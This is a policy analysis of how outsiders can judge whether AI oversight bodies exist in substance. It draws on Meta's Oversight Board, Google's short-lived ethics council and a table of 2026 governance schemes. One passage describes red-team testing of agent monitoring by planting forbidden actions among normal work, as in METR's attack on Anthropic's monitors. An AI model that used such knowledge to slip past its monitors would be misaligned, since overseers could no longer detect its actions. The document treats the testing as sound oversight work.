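A developer could meet every deadline in the table and still learn little about its safety. It might hand over, within five days, a log that nobody outside the company could interpret, or appoint independent directors who never asked difficult questions. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that people who have to hit a target tend to work towards it and neglect what it was meant to measure. Responsible Care's certificates had this problem.

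Better wording can make a rule harder to meet only on paper. If a rule says just that a developer must monitor its agents, a policy document could be enough to pass. It wouldn't be enough if the developer had to detect at least 95 of 100 forbidden actions that evaluators had secretly planted among the agents' normal work (the numbers are again invented). METR's test at Anthropic worked in a similar way, and it found weaknesses because the evaluator attacked the monitoring instead of reading about it.

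Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option, which would give a developer less time to prepare. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an audit when they find something unexpected, because a company can pass a narrow audit while leaving serious risks unexamined. They also suggest accounting for a developer's computing power, which could reveal a model it hadn't disclosed, and paying rewards to whistleblowers.

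A company determined to deceive its auditors might still succeed, particularly at the first two levels of assurance, but published terms would make the deception riskier. An engineer who knew that the company had kept a model out of an audit could point to the clause it had broken. If the company had promised only "appropriate access", it could reply that it had considered the omission appropriate.

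## How to tell whether a watchdog exists in substance

A watchdog could publish clear versions of all ten provisions and never examine a model. To judge whether it exists in substance, an outsider also needs evidence of what its founders have set up and what it has done since. That evidence usually builds up over years.

### Five stages and their evidence

1. **Announced.** The founders say publicly, in their own names, that they will create the body. A leak doesn't count.
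2. **Constituted.** The body is a legal entity with named directors and a stated sum of committed money. An outsider can look for a company registration, a list of directors who have accepted their seats, and a funding agreement.
3. **Terms published.** Anyone can read the rules on members, access, sanctions and the other provisions.
4. **Operating.** The body has staff, has completed reviews and has reported on them.
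5. **Tested.** The body has made an adverse finding against a company that pays for it, and the finding had a consequence, such as a delayed release or a fault that the company had to fix.

The first three stages require little from founders besides money. A watchdog that has completed reviews but never found fault may be overseeing careful companies, or it may fear losing their funding. The reviews alone can't show which. An adverse finding with a consequence is the first good evidence, and that evidence is stronger if the company had a lot to lose.

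The stages needn't come in this order. Founders may publish a charter before they register anything, and a law sets an agency's terms long before the agency hires staff. Public bodies have no paying members, so for them the last stage is an adverse finding against a company they oversee. Some don't seek that power. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, but it writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

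### How Meta's Oversight Board was built

Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, not on AI models. But it depends on funding from the company it judges, and public documents cover its whole history.

Mark Zuckerberg announced the plan for Facebook's Oversight Board in November 2018, before the company was renamed Meta. He promised that its decisions would be "transparent and binding", according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Facebook CEO regarding content governance & enforcement*. He wanted the board to exist by the end of 2019, iNFOnews' *The Latest* reported at the time. The fullest account is *The Facebook Oversight Board* by the legal scholar Kate Klonick, who interviewed the team that built it. She writes that Zuckerberg left open how the company would choose members and keep them independent. Some critics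 expected a publicity exercise that might never become real.

Facebook published a draft charter for its Oversight Board in January 2019 and then consulted 650 people from 88 countries at workshops and smaller meetings. The first workshop, in Singapore, went badly because the organisers expected feedback on the board, while the participants had come to learn what it would be and couldn't comment until they knew. Readers of the AI watchdog proposals in 2026 are in much the same position as the experts Facebook invited.

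The final charter came out on 17 September 2019, ten months after the announcement. Its nine pages covered members, powers, procedures and governance. Facebook (2019) also promised to release the trust documents and said that only the board could change its by-laws. New America, a think tank that had taken part in the consultation, thought the independent trust was a promising step but said nobody could evaluate the trust's impact until the board was operating.

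At that point the terms were public but the body did not yet exist. The trust dates from 16 October 2019, and the agreement for the company that runs the board is dated the next day. An amendment published by the Oversight Board (2023) gives both dates and names six individual trustees and one corporate trustee. Facebook committed $130 million in December 2019. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) made the trust responsible for reviewing the board's annual budget and formally appointing and removing members.

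Facebook had planned to name the members of its content oversight board by the end of 2019 but missed that date, saying it needed more time to consider candidates, according to Axios' *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* (2019). The by-laws followed in January 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that a new company would employ the board's staff under a director independent of Facebook's executives, although the money still came from Facebook. The first 20 members joined in May 2020.

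The board began choosing cases in October 2020 and published its first five decisions in January 2021, 26 months after the announcement. It overruled Facebook in four of them, and the posts went back up.

### Binding rulings and advice

The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Its recommendations on wider policy don't, though Meta has to answer them publicly within 60 days.

In 2024 the Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals (*2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, 2025). Of those decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta changes its mind after learning that the board has picked a case. The prospect of a review was therefore often enough to get a post restored or removed, though reversing a decision on one post requires very little of Meta.

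The Oversight Board's advice to Meta concerns bigger matters, and its record is harder to interpret. In its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board credits Meta with implementing 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report for 2024 gives a similar figure, 74 percent of 317, but that includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. The share that Meta adopted because of the board is therefore probably lower. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta counts 326 recommendations that it had responded to by the end of 2025, but those responses can include refusals.

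Some of the board's advice changed what Meta did. The board examined "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Harmful posts could stay up for weeks while awaiting that review. The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta later reported that it was resolving 90 percent of these reviews far faster. But the public had learned of cross-check from a whistleblower rather than from the board. The board says it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". The board also asked Meta to publish regular data on how accurately it enforces its rule on violent threats, and Meta has not done so.

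Meta can also make major changes before its Oversight Board comments on them. Zuckerberg began ending the company's fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, and in April the board criticised him for acting "hastily".

The Oversight Board has therefore passed the fifth stage for posts but not for Meta's larger decisions. An AI watchdog could end up the same way if it can make a developer repair one safeguard but can only advise on whether to release the model.

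### Dependence on one funder

Meta has added to the trust three times since 2019, announcing $150 million in 2022, $30 million in 2024 and a further sum in May 2026. It can't take back what it has paid in, but it chooses whether to contribute more.

In the spring of 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year. Meta had also signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028 and told members it might stop paying after that. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. A few weeks later Carozza, the board's co-chair, announced new funding through 2028. His statement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, gives no amount, but Rooprai and Singh of Reuters put it at $13 million.

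The first $130 million averaged about $22 million a year, so $13 million for one more year looks like a sharp drop, though it is hard to be sure because the trust may hold unspent money. Accounts of 2024 also differ. Rooprai and Singh describe a promise of at least $30 million a year for three years, while the board's annual report describes a single $30 million contribution.

Nothing in these reports shows that Meta was punishing the board. According to Platformer, Meta wanted to save money for AI infrastructure and was automating more of its safety work. The board has also kept ruling against Meta, which funds it. In September 2026 it ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local politician (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, 2026). Meta said it would take the video down, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart (*Hamis AI-videók*, 2026). The next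 month the board criticised Meta for removing posts about American protests and a Brazilian election (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026).

Depending on Meta for money hasn't silenced the Oversight Board, but the board could still be shrunk or closed without any dispute over a ruling. The board hoped other platforms would adopt similar oversight, perhaps through the board itself, but none has. Users bring nearly all its appeals, and Meta referred only eight cases in 2024, so Meta can't deprive it of work by withholding referrals. An AI watchdog might lack that protection. If it saw only the models developers chose to submit, it would depend on them for cases as well as money.

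### Google's council of 2019

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members and planned to meet four times that year. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned before Google dissolved the council.

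Google's council had named members but no separate legal entity, no publicly committed funding and no authority over the company's projects. It never got past the first stage, and Google could end it with a short statement. Zuckerberg's November 2018 announcement looked weaker at the time because it named nobody.

### Where the AI bodies stood in early December 2026

The table gives the highest stage that a document supports. For laws and voluntary commitments, it shows how far the scheme has progressed, even where no new body is planned.

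| Body or scheme | Stage | Supporting document and date | Not found, or still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Announced | His essay, 14 July 2026 | Legal entity, money, charter |
| Federal watchdog under the SEC | None | No public document; press reports, July and August 2026 | Trump declined to create it |
| Amodei's federal regulator | Announced as a proposal | His essays, June and November 2026 | A law |
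| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Announced, by one of three founders | OpenAI's statement of 15 September 2026, in The Straits Times | First-hand confirmation of the name, legal entity, charter |
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating, but doesn't inspect members | Founders' announcement, July 2023; information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | Any finding against a member |
| White House accord | Terms published, in outline | One-page text, 29 September 2026; dates in a White House statement, 3 December 2026 | Auditors' names and reports |
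| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Operating, by Anthropic's account | Amodei's September essay; his statement in November 2026 | Contract, reports under the new arrangement |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Announced | Altman's pledge, September 2026 | Contract, start date |
| Federal review of models' hacking abilities | Terms published, in part | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | The framework finalised in August, any result |
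| CAISSI, the US testing centre | Operating | Testing agreements, 5 May 2026; chemistry benchmark, October 2026 | Model assessments since August |
| UK AI Security Institute | Operating | Its own statement, 12 October 2026 | It seeks no power to impose requirements |
| California's register of auditors | Terms published | AB 1405, 9 September 2026 | The register, due by 1 January 2029 |
| California's verification organisations | Terms published, in part | SB 813, 9 September 2026 | Selection criteria, due by 1 January 2028 |
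| Illinois audits | Terms published | SB 315, 6 July 2026 | First audits, from 1 January 2028 |
| California incident reports | Terms published, duty in force | SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | First public summary, due in 2027 |
| New York incident reports | Terms published | RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | First public summary, due in 2028 |
| EU incident reports | Terms published, duty in force | AI Act; code of practice, 2025 | A published case |
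| California's licensed verifiers | Announced as a proposal | State report, 18 November 2026 | A law |
| Federal verification organisations | Announced as a proposal | FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | A law |
| Australia's regulator | Announced | Government announcement, 10 November 2026 | Draft law, thresholds, start date |
| Paris call's early-warning scheme | Announced | The call, November 2026 | Operator, budget |
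| Pilot for sharing near misses | Under discussion | Lawrence Wong's account of the 28 October 2026 meeting | Members, budget, start date |
| International security-incident registry | Proposed by outsiders | Scientists' open letter, 13 October 2026 | A founder |
| Appia Foundation | Unclear | OpenAI's description; no founding document found | Charter, money, directors |

None of these entries reaches the fifth stage. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI, but METR had no power to impose a consequence. The schemes with the most detailed terms are state laws, and several of their main dates fall in 2028 or 2029.

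### Ways to be misled

A report that a watchdog has launched can be wrong even if other outlets repeat it. Archyde's account of the Standards Authority was probably wrong. A reader can check whether an article links to a charter or quotes a director, because a real launch would normally have both.

Endorsements can also mislead. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* said the industry had "coalesced around a plan" in July, after the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised Hassabis's essay within a day. None of them had committed money or a model, and Elon Musk of xAI later opposed the federal version.

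Well-known names are weak evidence too, as Google's council showed. The people the three companies considered for the Standards Authority would bring expertise and contacts, but they couldn't make a developer hand over a model unless the charter gave them that right. A famous director might embarrass the founders by resigning in protest, though that is a poor substitute for the power to act.

A body that has a full rulebook but has never used its final sanction is harder to judge. Responsible Care never expelled a member. INPO had never suspended one as of 2007, but it did apply smaller consequences, such as poor ratings and follow-up checks. An unused final sanction may mean that the earlier steps work, so an outsider should look for evidence of those steps before concluding that the rules aren't enforced.

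An outsider can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a body that works in private. INPO's plant reports are confidential, so someone who counted only published findings would have placed it well below its real stage. An AI watchdog could avoid this by publishing how many reviews it had completed and how many problems developers had fixed, and by naming an outside authority that could confirm the numbers. Without that information, outsiders can't tell a secretive watchdog from an inactive one. If CAISSI has published no assessments since August, for example, it may be testing models in secret or hardly testing at all.

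### Documents to look for in early 2027

After 31 December 2026, the six signatories of the White House accord should have produced:

- **A public announcement of the process for internal controls.** According to Reuters, these controls are meant to ensure that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways", so the announcement should explain how the company will detect that. If a company has announced nothing, it has missed a date it agreed to. Readers should check for a joint announcement first.
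- **An external auditor.** A company could hire one by the deadline without naming it. An announcement should ideally include the scope of the audit, the date of the contract and the auditor's qualifications. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wrote about the last of these in November. The summary of her article, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells this kind of service, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.
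- **An internal team.** The name of its head would let outsiders see whether that person also runs the work the team is supposed to check. Again, the company could form the team without announcing it.

Two state laws should also produce documents in 2027. Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January, so large developers should have safety frameworks that outsiders can read. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due during the year. California defines incidents narrowly, so an empty summary would be weak evidence of a safe year.

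After 31 January 2027, there are two more things to look for under the accord:

- **The minimum internal standards.** The companies committed to having these, not to publishing them, so a missing text doesn't prove a breach. It would mean that outsiders couldn't judge what a successful audit was worth.
- **The board committee's members and the date of its meeting.** The companies only said they would aim to meet by then. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, and their annual proxy statements, usually published in spring, describe their board committees. If there was no sign of the committee there, that would be stronger evidence than silence in February.

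If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch the Standards Authority in early 2027, an outsider should look for its registration, directors, funding agreement, charter and first standards. Delaware, where many American companies register, has a free online register searchable by name, though the founders could use another state or another name. To get the limited antitrust protection that Congress gives to standards organisations, the body must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work. The agencies then publish a notice in the Federal Register. Notification is optional, so a missing notice would mean only that the body hadn't obtained that protection.

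Some records, including audited spending, wouldn't be available until well after the launch. An American non-profit generally files an annual tax return that the public can read, but a body founded in January 2027 that used the calendar year wouldn't owe its first return until May 2028. The charter and the list of directors should be available at launch, because the founders need both to run the body. A body that launched with a press release and neither of these documents would still be at the first stage.

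If the companies don't launch the Standards Authority by the end of March, they will have missed their reported target, but they might still succeed. Facebook named members five months after its target date. At Facebook's pace, counting from OpenAI's statement in September 2026, the Standards Authority would publish a charter in July 2027 and make its first adverse finding in November 2028. It could move faster because it can copy much of FINRA's design and its founders already work together in the Frontier Model Forum.
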